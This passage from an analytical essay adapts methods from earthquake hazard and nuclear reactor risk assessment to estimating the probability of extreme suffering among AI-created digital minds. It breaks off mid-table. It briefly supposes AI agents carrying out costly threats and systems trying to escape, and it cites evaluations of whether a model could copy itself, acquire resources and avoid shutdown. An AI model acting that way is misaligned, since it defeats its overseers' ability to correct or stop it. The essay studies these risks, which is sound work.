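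While the research continued, the Department of Energy submitted lower curves to the NRC, based on two methods. One used the strength of the rock. The other limited how much stress an earthquake could release, and it lowered the hazard more. A new panel of experts based this limit on earthquake measurements and laboratory experiments, so the analysis again relied on judgement, but at a different point.

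The research programme's final report in 2013 concluded that the 1998 mean curve significantly overstated the hazard, even between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, the range the experts had been thinking about. In that range, the main reason was that newer models, based on many more recordings, predicted weaker shaking. By then the repository's future looked bleak, and nobody was planning a new hazard study.

### Asking Swiss experts for a maximum

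PEGASOS, the next Level 4 study, estimated the earthquake hazard at Switzerland's four nuclear plant sites, down to annual probabilities of 10⁻⁷. It ended in 2004 and involved 21 experts from across Europe, according to Studer's *Site Amplification Studies for NPP Sites in Switzerland*. Largely because of the experience at Yucca Mountain, the organisers required experts to state an upper limit on the shaking. *PEGASOS Project Report Vol.1* (swissnuclear, 2024) lists maximum horizontal motion, maximum vertical motion and the upper tail among what ground-motion experts had to supply.

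The organisers also required experts to express uncertainty by putting weights on particular models, instead of drawing a bell curve around a median. Experts could add a new model only if they gave a technical reason for it, so they could no longer introduce the possibility of a 3 g median just by widening a range.

The maximums were harder to set. The experts received simulations of earthquakes that combined extreme conditions, such as a rupture that travels very fast and releases its energy abruptly, and could choose the worst combination they found credible. But as Hanks and colleagues observed, this mostly replaced an arbitrary choice of maximum shaking with an arbitrary choice of worst-case earthquake. The experts also tended to raise their maximums as the project went on. They thought very strong shaking was very unlikely, but when they had to defend a specific limit, they couldn't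 explain why slightly stronger shaking was impossible.

Renault's *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* describes how, after PEGASOS, the Swiss power companies paid for a second project to reduce the uncertainties with more data and better models.

### When the argument may be wrong

A physical limit rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

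P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A calculation provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the calculation is right. Suppose that this is 10⁻⁹, that there is a 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10⁻³ if there is one. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The answer is a thousand times higher than the calculated probability, and it would be almost the same if the calculation had given 10⁻¹⁵. If the catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. The correction matters only for tiny probabilities. If the calculation had given 1%, adding one in a million would have made no practical difference. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of the expert who gave 1 in 30 million because she was certain that software can't suffer.

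A 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, but researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 per 1,000 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. High stakes don't prevent mistakes either. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had neglected the lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

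Ord and colleagues tested the idea on particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a collider in New York at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their new estimate was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the original conclusion held despite the gap.

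The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

For extreme suffering, the chance of a flaw in the argument would be much higher than 10⁻³. Ord and his co-authors break down the probability that an argument is sound into the chance that its theory is adequate, the chance that the model built on the theory is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct. A panel might be 80% sure of its theory of consciousness, 80% sure that its event tree covers the important routes, and 99% sure of its arithmetic. The product is about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that something important is wrong. If the panel calculates a probability of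 one in a million, the overall probability depends almost entirely on P(X | not A), the probability of the outcome if the argument is unsound.

### Setting the last term without another guess

Ord and his co-authors call P(X | not A) the most difficult part of the formula to estimate, and a panel that just picks a number for it has replaced one guess with another. The panel can sometimes do better by asking what it would have believed without the argument. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery. Someone who calculates that Bob has a tiny chance of winning may have misunderstood the lottery, which might even be fixed. But they have no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so the possible misunderstanding doesn't raise his chances.

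At Yucca Mountain, an analyst who doubted the physical limit could fall back on the 1998 curve. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the limit is wrong. If it is right, shaking above 6.5 m/s is impossible. If it is wrong, the 1998 study gives such shaking a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷. The result is

0 × 0.99 + 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹,

which is below the regulators' threshold of 10⁻⁸. Seismologists also think that the 1998 curve is too high, so the true figure is probably lower still. Even an imperfect limit can reduce an estimate a hundredfold if there is a reasonable estimate to fall back on. A panel on extreme suffering could create one by asking for each expert's overall probability at the start, before anyone presents an argument for why it should be tiny. That first answer would still be a guess, but nobody could have chosen it to make the correction come out large or small.

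A second argument also helps if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. Several theories predict that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Under current physics, one that didn't evaporate should keep its electric charge, and natural black holes of this kind would already have done visible damage. If that reasoning failed too, the long survival of certain dense stars would rule out a black hole that could quickly consume the Earth. Estimates of the risk of suffering in digital minds could likewise draw on both a philosopher's argument that software can't feel anything and an economist's argument that nobody would pay to run trillions of miserable minds. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%.

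Sometimes a panel needs only a threshold for the last term, not an exact value. Suppose a government would act on a one in 100,000 chance of extreme suffering, and there is a 10% chance that a reassuring argument is flawed. The government can rely on the argument only if the chance of extreme suffering would still be below one in 10,000 if the argument were flawed. Experts may find it easier to judge whether the chance is below this threshold than to estimate it.

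The formula can also be abused. Anyone could claim a one in 1,000 chance that the sceptics are wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if they are, and so assign a probability of at least one in a million to any disaster they can describe. But it is easy to describe more than a million mutually exclusive disasters, and they can't all be that likely, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The more specific the scenario, the smaller P(X | not A) has to be. Ord and his co-authors discuss a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, and reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

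### Looking at the far end of the curve

A panel on extreme suffering could easily repeat the Yucca Mountain mistake. Suppose it asks its experts only about levels of distress they find easy to imagine. They give a 10% chance that digital minds will spend more than 10⁸ years in inescapable distress by 2100, and a 1% chance of more than 10¹⁰ years. Two analysts then extrapolate from these two answers to higher levels of distress. One draws a straight line on logarithmic axes, so that each hundredfold increase in distress divides the probability by ten. The other fits a lognormal distribution.

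| Distress exceeds (years) | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10% | 10% |
| 10¹⁰ | 1% | 1% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

The results differ by a factor of 20 at 10¹⁴ years, the threshold proposed earlier for extreme suffering, and by a factor of several million at 10²⁰ years. No expert has said anything about the 10¹⁴-year level. The panel should therefore ask about it directly and use milder outcomes only to check that the answers are consistent.

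Experts should also see what their answers imply. To reach 10²⁰ years of distress between 2050 and 2100, two billion billion minds would have to run at once. If each used as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, they would need more than 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An expert who had accepted the straight line might reconsider on learning that it gives this outcome a one in 10 million chance. But experts may also adjust their answers until they look respectable, which is why SSHAC panels handle early results carefully. To limit this, each expert could write down answers and reasons before seeing their own extended curve, and no one else's, and the panel could publish the answers from before and after. Anyone who widens a range at this stage should have to say whether they have become less sure of the upper end, the lower end or both.

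Power might also limit the tail at 10¹⁴ years. Reaching that total in the same 50 years would take an average of two trillion minds. At 20 watts each, they would need 40 terawatts, about twice what humanity uses today, which would be hard to reach on Earth by 2100. But nobody knows the least power that a mind needs. At 0.2 watts each, the same two trillion minds would need only about 2% of today's power use, and power would no longer set the limit. As with the Swiss experts' worst-case earthquakes, this approach replaces an arbitrary choice about the outcome with one about a cause, though engineers and neuroscientists can at least study this cause. A panel that relied on the 40-terawatt figure would have to estimate the probability that minds can run on so much less, and the probability of extreme suffering if they can.

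## Checking estimates against evidence

A panel on extreme suffering could get any of dozens of assumptions wrong, such as how little power a mind needs, and its own members are badly placed to notice. Outsiders can audit the process by checking whether the panel read the evidence, heard its critics and multiplied correctly. They can also compare the panel's estimates with what happens in the world. Seismologists and nuclear engineers have tried both. Audits are easier to copy, but a panel could pass a thorough audit and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

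### Reviewers who join at the start

The SSHAC reviewers, whom the NRC calls a participatory peer review panel, start work when the study does, whereas journal reviewers usually start once a paper is finished. The panel starts early because a finished hazard study has cost millions of dollars and is very hard to change. It comments on the project plan, sends the team written comments after each workshop, questions the model before the final calculations and reviews the draft report.

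The reviewers finish by writing a closure letter, which the team prints in its report. In it, they assess whether the team followed the process, considered the available data and models, and justified its choices. They don't certify that the hazard at a site is 0.7 g, because they have no way of knowing.

A panel reviewing estimates of extreme suffering could certify similar things. For instance, its members could ask a philosopher who thinks software can't feel anything whether the report states that view fairly. But reviewers who spend two years with a team may come to share its assumptions, so it would be worth adding one or two who see only the final draft.

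### What the Lewis review found

Rasmussen's team circulated a draft of its reactor study in 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments. Harold Lewis's review committee judged that the team had answered some of the good comments badly or not at all. The committee's seven members included past critics and past defenders of the study. One member, Robert Budnitz, later led the committee that designed the SSHAC process.

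In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) upheld the method. They called event trees and fault trees the best tool available and wanted the NRC to use them more. The study they reviewed had already proved useful. It had traced the largest contribution to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978.

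They were much harder on the calculations, which they found almost impossible to follow. They couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, which lowered it. They were certain only that the study's error range was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

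One example from Lewis and colleagues concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, so three independent rods would all fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disables the neighbouring rods as well, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of the two and got 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". Nobody believed the rods were fully independent, so the lower figure deserved almost no weight. An ordinary average would have given roughly 10⁻⁶.

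The committee also used evidence that had not been available for the study. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, the whole emergency shutdown system had failed. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, the committee estimated the chance that such a system would fail when needed at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four or five times the study's estimate.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare reactor designs. The industry disagreed with the NRC about the figure. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overestimated the risks, and at worst had underestimated them by less than a factor of four. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an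 interviewer's suggestion that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It lost cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open, and its operators misread what was happening. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the Lewis review had criticized the NRC for neglecting both. The study was therefore a good guide to how a reactor might melt, although nobody could vouch for its estimate of how often that would happen.

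### Rocks that have not fallen

To directly test an estimate of the shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years, seismologists would have to record earthquakes at a site for tens of thousands of years. They can instead study precariously balanced rocks, like those near Yucca Mountain. If a rock is still standing, that is evidence that shaking strong enough to topple it has not occurred since it became precarious.

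Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, studied seven precariously balanced boulders at Double Rock, on the Californian coast near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and only 6 km from a major fault. They used each boulder's shape to work out how easily it would topple. To find out how long the boulders had been that fragile, they measured beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays. The boulders had kept their present shapes for about 21,000 years.

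Each branch of the site's logic tree implies a yearly rate r at which shaking should topple the most fragile boulder. The probability that the boulder is still standing is then

e^(−21,000r).

The researchers removed every branch that gave the boulder less than a 5% chance of still standing, meaning any on which it should topple more often than about once in 7,000 years. The mean estimate of the ground acceleration with a 10⁻⁴ yearly probability of being exceeded fell from 1.02 g to 0.74 g, and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%.

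A later study of balanced rocks 15 km from the San Andreas fault led to an even larger correction. Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles* reports that the strongest shaking expected there once in 10,000 years is 65% weaker than seismologists had thought. The San Andreas is one of the best-studied faults in the world, and the earlier estimate used standard methods.

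A 5% cut-off is crude because it removes a branch on which the boulder had a 4.9% chance of surviving but leaves one with a 5.1% chance at full weight. The San Andreas team used Bayes' rule, which multiplies each branch's weight by the probability of the evidence on that branch. Suppose two branches start with equal weights, and the boulder should topple once in 5,000 years on the first and once in 50,000 years on the second. The chance that it stays upright for 21,000 years is 1.5% on the first and 66% on the second, so the first ends up with about 2% of the weight. A panel on extreme suffering could treat any new evidence the same way if its experts can estimate how probable that evidence is under each of their models.

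Rood and colleagues point out that balanced rocks can only lower a hazard estimate. If the true hazard were higher than the mean curve, the rocks would probably have fallen, and geologists would have had nothing to measure.

### Did the hazard maps fail?

Written records allow a test over shorter periods. A hazard map shows, for each place, the shaking that should be exceeded once in some number of years T, on average. Salditch and Stein (2021), in *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits*, explain that the share of places where shaking exceeds the map's value within t years should be

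1 − e^(−t/T).

If a seismic hazard map has a return period of 475 years, shaking should exceed the mapped values at 10% of sites within 50 years and at 29% within 162 years. A map whose values no earthquake ever exceeded would therefore be wrong too.

*Using historical intensity data to assess hazard map performance in California* (2020) describes a test of hazard models against 46,502 observations from 62 earthquakes over 162 years. The strongest shaking was weaker than the models predicted. *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (Northwestern University, 2024) reports that maps of Japan, Italy, Nepal and France also seemed to predict too much shaking, although different groups made them. In Pierce Onos's *Earthquake hazard maps may overestimate shaking dangers* (2020), the seismologist Seth Stein gives three possible explanations: the models could be wrong,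 the historical data could be wrong, or the period could have been unusually quiet.

Much of the discrepancy between seismic hazard maps and historical observations came from how researchers compared them. The maps predict acceleration or velocity, but most of the historical observations are intensities, which researchers assign by reading old accounts of cracked walls and fallen chimneys, so one has to be converted into the other. If the conversion equation turns a predicted acceleration into an intensity of 8 when it should be 7, the map will appear to overpredict even where the ground shook exactly as predicted. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, identified these equations as the main cause. The researchers now see no fundamental problem with hazard mapping, though a particular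 map may still predict too much or too little shaking.

This doesn't contradict the evidence from the balanced rocks, which covers many thousands of years rather than the few centuries in historical records. But it took several years to discover that maps of five countries had failed a test largely because of how they were tested. A forecast about suffering would be far more vulnerable to this problem. If observers in 2100 defined distress differently from the panel, they could judge a correct forecast badly wrong.

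### Counting meltdowns

The 1975 estimate was one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melt. There have been three well-known accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

Whether the estimate passes depends on which accidents are counted and how. Chernobyl had a design that Rasmussen's team never studied. At Fukushima, one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, which could count as one accident or three. Some early reactors, including Fermi 1 in Michigan and two at Saint-Laurent in France, had accidents that melted only a small part of their fuel.

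| What counts | Number | Reactor-years (approximate) | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 rate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents at ordinary water-cooled reactors anywhere | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| Major accidents at any power reactor | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
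| Major accidents plus the three small melts | 6 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.06% |

The observed rates are all higher than predicted and within a factor of about two of each other. But a test at the 5% significance level would reject the 1975 estimate only on the last two of the five counts. The fourth row is the least fair, because the calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent. Even the best count is an imperfect test, because Rasmussen's team examined only two American reactors in detail and owners everywhere changed their plants after each accident.

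Anyone who decides how to count accidents after seeing them can also choose whether an estimate looks accurate. A panel on extreme suffering should therefore decide in advance how to count difficult cases. The question proposed earlier does this for copies of a mind by counting each running copy separately.

### When nothing has happened

If an event has a probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no events is approximately

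p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 5% survival limit for the boulder is an example of it.

When the Lewis committee reported, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record showed, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 100 a year, which is 200 times the study's estimate of one in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the committee, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence in a probability far below the limit set by operating experience.

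For AI, the limit is too loose to be useful. Ten years without an extreme-suffering outcome would show only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability had been below about 26% (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%). That record would be weak evidence about the next ten years, because nobody has yet built the systems that could run trillions of minds. A forecast for 2100 is a single trial. If the outcome doesn't occur, an expert who gave it a one-in-a-million chance will have assigned the actual result a probability only 0.1% higher than an expert who gave it a one-in-1,000 chance.

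Scoring rules can't get around this. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and a forecaster says q. On the Brier score, the average cost of the mistake is

2(q − p)².

If the true probability of an event is 10⁻⁶, a forecast of 10⁻³ adds about 0.000002 to the expected penalty under the Brier score. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.02, or 10,000 times as much, though few people would consider it the more serious mistake. The logarithmic score is better because it penalises the thousandfold error about a twentieth as much as the 60% forecast. But the organisers would still need about 3,000 questions about events this rare, with none of the events occurring, to have strong evidence against a forecaster who keeps saying 10⁻³.

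Anyone who draws a whole curve faces a more general problem, because no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends this theorem and shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. A forecaster can always mix a tiny amount of some other distribution into the right one, which completely changes the extremes but barely changes the score.

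Their alternative is to look only at outcomes above a high threshold and check both how often they occur and how far they exceed it. This works for heavy rain in Europe, where weather stations have recorded many extreme days, but it can't work for an outcome with no observations above any threshold.

### Consistency and second panels

Nobody can score the forecast itself, so a panel has to rely on indirect checks. The easiest is to test whether each expert's answers are coherent, ideally by asking for the overall probability and the probabilities of the steps leading to it on different days. Suppose an expert gives 0.1% for extreme suffering by 2100, 10% for a serious conflict between AI systems and 5% for extreme suffering if such a conflict occurs. The last two imply at least 0.5%, so she must change at least one answer, and her reason for the change may be more useful than the new number.

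However, an expert's estimates can easily be consistent without being accurate. An expert who answers "one in a trillion" to every question about suffering will almost never contradict herself, whatever the truth is.

A second panel tests whether the result depends on who took part. The 2022 extinction tournament gives an idea of how much difference to expect. The middle 90% of its non-zero answers about AI ran from one in a million to 37%. If the logarithms of those answers are roughly normally distributed, the geometric means of two ten-person panels drawn at random from such a group would typically differ by a factor of about six. A sixfold difference between two panels on extreme suffering would therefore be unremarkable, but a thousandfold difference would suggest that the panels had worked differently or interpreted the question differently.

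### Predicting other forecasters

People work harder on a forecast when they expect someone to score it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts that events will never resolve. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, since the truth is the most obvious answer for both teams to converge on.

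Ezra Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris an experiment that tested forecasting incentives on questions whose answers would soon be known. About 1,500 members of the public took part, in three groups of 500. One group gave forecasts without a reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

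In another study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without a policy that the government adopted, so these estimates could not be scored in the ordinary way either.

The method can reward forecasters for agreeing without doing any research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could answer zero, and none of them would gain by changing that answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always makes an effort, and if they all expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The method also gives a forecaster a reason to ignore evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen. A large team is less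 likely to miss such evidence. If each of its 50 members independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

Careful research probably does not lead everyone to the same answer about extreme suffering. Under reciprocal scoring, an expert who believes the probability is 1% but expects the other team's median to be 0.01% will earn more by answering 0.01%, even if she is right. The superforecasters in the 1,500-person experiment were a good target because they had a record of accuracy on similar questions, but nobody has such a record on the suffering of digital minds. Reciprocal scoring could still show whether experts understand their opponents, and it would be safer to use it on individual steps, such as how fast computing power will grow, than on the final probability.

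### Near misses at reactors

Core melts are rare, but events that get part of the way to one are more common. In 1979, on the advice of Lewis and colleagues, the NRC began a programme to study these events, which are called accident precursors. Its analysts go through the incident reports that plants must file. For each serious incident, they use an event tree to calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

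In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the cooling water. NRC analysts put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often melts should happen. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 40 precursors with a probability of 10⁻⁴ each and three with a probability of 10⁻². The sum is 0.034, or about one melt in 29,000 reactor-years. The estimate can change without a melt, so regulators can learn from experience much sooner than the rule of three allows. But each probability comes from an event tree, so the estimate leaves out any branch missing from the tree. The programme's first report, in 1982, implied a melt every few hundred reactor-years, and an industry institute objected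 that this rate was about 30 times too high.

A similar record for extreme suffering might include events like these:

| Route | Possible precursor | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between AI systems | In ordinary use, an AI agent carries out a costly threat after the threat has failed | The agent controls few resources |
| Failed alignment | A bug reverses a goal that concerns suffering | Developers notice and stop the system |
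| A cruel ruler | A government uses AI guards to run a prison where human guards had refused orders | The victims are mortal, and outsiders can intervene |
| Suffering as a by-product | A company keeps running many copies of a system that consistently tries to escape its state | The number of copies is limited, and the system may feel nothing |

The bug at OpenAI that trained a model to produce badly rated outputs would be a mild case of the second. An NRC analyst could use records of pumps and valves to calculate how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. Nobody has such records for the barriers in the right-hand column. The barriers' strength will also change as AI systems become more capable, so a bug that was harmless in a weak model might be harmful in a strong one.

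A panel could use precursors without claiming to know these probabilities. Each expert would write down in advance how far their estimate would move if a listed event occurred within five years, and how far it would move if the event did not occur. The panel would also need to specify how it will count these events, because reports of strange behaviour will increase as more people use AI agents and more researchers look for it.

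### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the one serious attempt so far to find early signs that would settle a dispute about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an "adversarial collaboration". Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the institute found through its funder and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31 hours.

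A sceptical group and a worried group forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to a top question to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points.

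The sceptics' answers explain why the expected change is so small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Consistency then fixes what they should believe if the finding doesn't come. Their present estimate must be the average of the two possibilities, so

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x,

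which makes x about 0.091%. A warning would multiply their estimate by ten, while its absence would lower it by less than a tenth. For them, the question is useful mainly as an alarm.

The two sides disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, a collapse in population and very low human wellbeing. The worried group put the chance of at least one at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

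Neither figure is an estimate of the probability of extreme suffering, because the set of outcomes includes quick extinction and excludes a future with miserable digital minds and contented humans. But the answers show that experts can appear to disagree mostly because the question has a deadline. Two experts whose probabilities of extreme suffering by 2100 differ 200-fold might differ very little on the probability that it ever happens, and a panel would find this out only by asking for both.

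Most of the short-run questions resolve in 2030. The institute's researchers leave open how far people should trust the more accurate side's forecasts for 2100. They also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests some participants were relying on each other as much as on the arguments.

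## Where the comparison with earthquakes and reactors fails

A clearer question, a better panel and tougher reviewers would all improve an estimate of the probability of extreme suffering. But seismologists study a hazard that has struck many times, in much the same way, whatever anyone predicted, and forecasters of extreme suffering would still have no such record. Seismologists also have an agreed unit and some outcomes to check their estimates against. Hazard analysts face milder versions of most of these problems, and some of their remedies would carry over.

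### Earthquakes repeat

Nobody has recorded the kind of shaking that would hit Yucca Mountain once in 100 million years, but seismologists have recorded thousands of smaller earthquakes and can crush rock in a laboratory. Scientists estimate the risk from giant asteroids in a similar way. As Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out what size of impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide.

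Slavery and factory farming are smaller cases of mass suffering, but no known law relates their frequency to that of something a thousand times worse. Most of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome also depend on machines that nobody has built.

Having records doesn't guarantee that estimates will agree. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that research on dangerous influenza strains will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

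Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with human error. No law of physics gives the chance that an operator will misread a dial, but operators repeat the same tasks, so engineers can count their mistakes. AI researchers have one advantage here, because they can run the same model through the same bargaining game 10,000 times. That would give them a good estimate of how often each outcome occurs with that model in that game, but not with the model that replaces it.

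### The next model is a different hazard

Volcanic activity near Yucca Mountain also changes, but over millions of years. The Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* covers only the next 10,000 years, and its experts relied mainly on the past 5 million years, a record 500 times as long as the forecast. A forecast of extreme suffering from 2027 to 2100 covers 74 years, about 18 times as long as people have been using ChatGPT.

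The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe only today's AI, and people are worried about later systems.

Volcanologists deal with change partly by repeating elicitations. According to *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the 1996 study combined the judgments of ten experts, who had about 15 years of site data. They put the chance that magma would cut through the repository at about one in 60 million a year, slightly too high for the Department of Energy to leave eruptions out of its safety assessment. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* reports that an aerial magnetic survey in 1999 raised the possibility of more buried volcanoes nearby, and that a second elicitation,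 completed in 2008, produced a broader range than the first despite the better data.

A panel estimating AI risks would have to repeat its questions every few months, but it could make some answers last longer by tying them to abilities instead of dates. An estimate of the chance that bargaining fails between two systems that can read each other's code may still be useful in ten years, whereas an estimate of the chance that it fails in 2040 will need revising with each new model. Someone would still have to estimate when, or whether, AI systems will have that ability.

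### Opponents who can read the forecast

A saboteur might pick the weakest target, but an earthquake's location doesn't depend on which buildings are weakest. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff once wrote that no established method existed for estimating the probability of sabotage at a nuclear facility. The National Academies' *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) reached the same conclusion about terrorist attacks on used reactor fuel, and added that nobody could compare their probability with that of other attacks. According to its chapter "Terrorist Attacks on Spent Fuel Storage", this is because analysts can't list every possible attack, and because the probability of each depends on attackers' motives, skills and equipment.

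The committee therefore studied how much damage various attacks could do, without saying how likely they were. The regulator handles sabotage through rules. Plants must be able to defeat a specified attacking force, mock attacks test their guards, and managers watch staff for signs of trouble. Such rules can reduce the risk, but it is hard to tell by how much when nobody has measured it. A later committee reported in the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) that the regulator's staff could not adequately explain how they judged whether the measures against insiders worked. It also thought the 2006 report's concern with numbers was too narrow, since working through scenarios, likelihoods and consequences can show where security is weak even if the likelihoods are rough.

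Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how well-calibrated experts can still give bad advice about an opponent. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect B's target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both targets lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attackers seem certain to choose B, so protecting B looks best. But they may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack will work. These are the expected deaths:

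| What the attackers can find out | Protect B only | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
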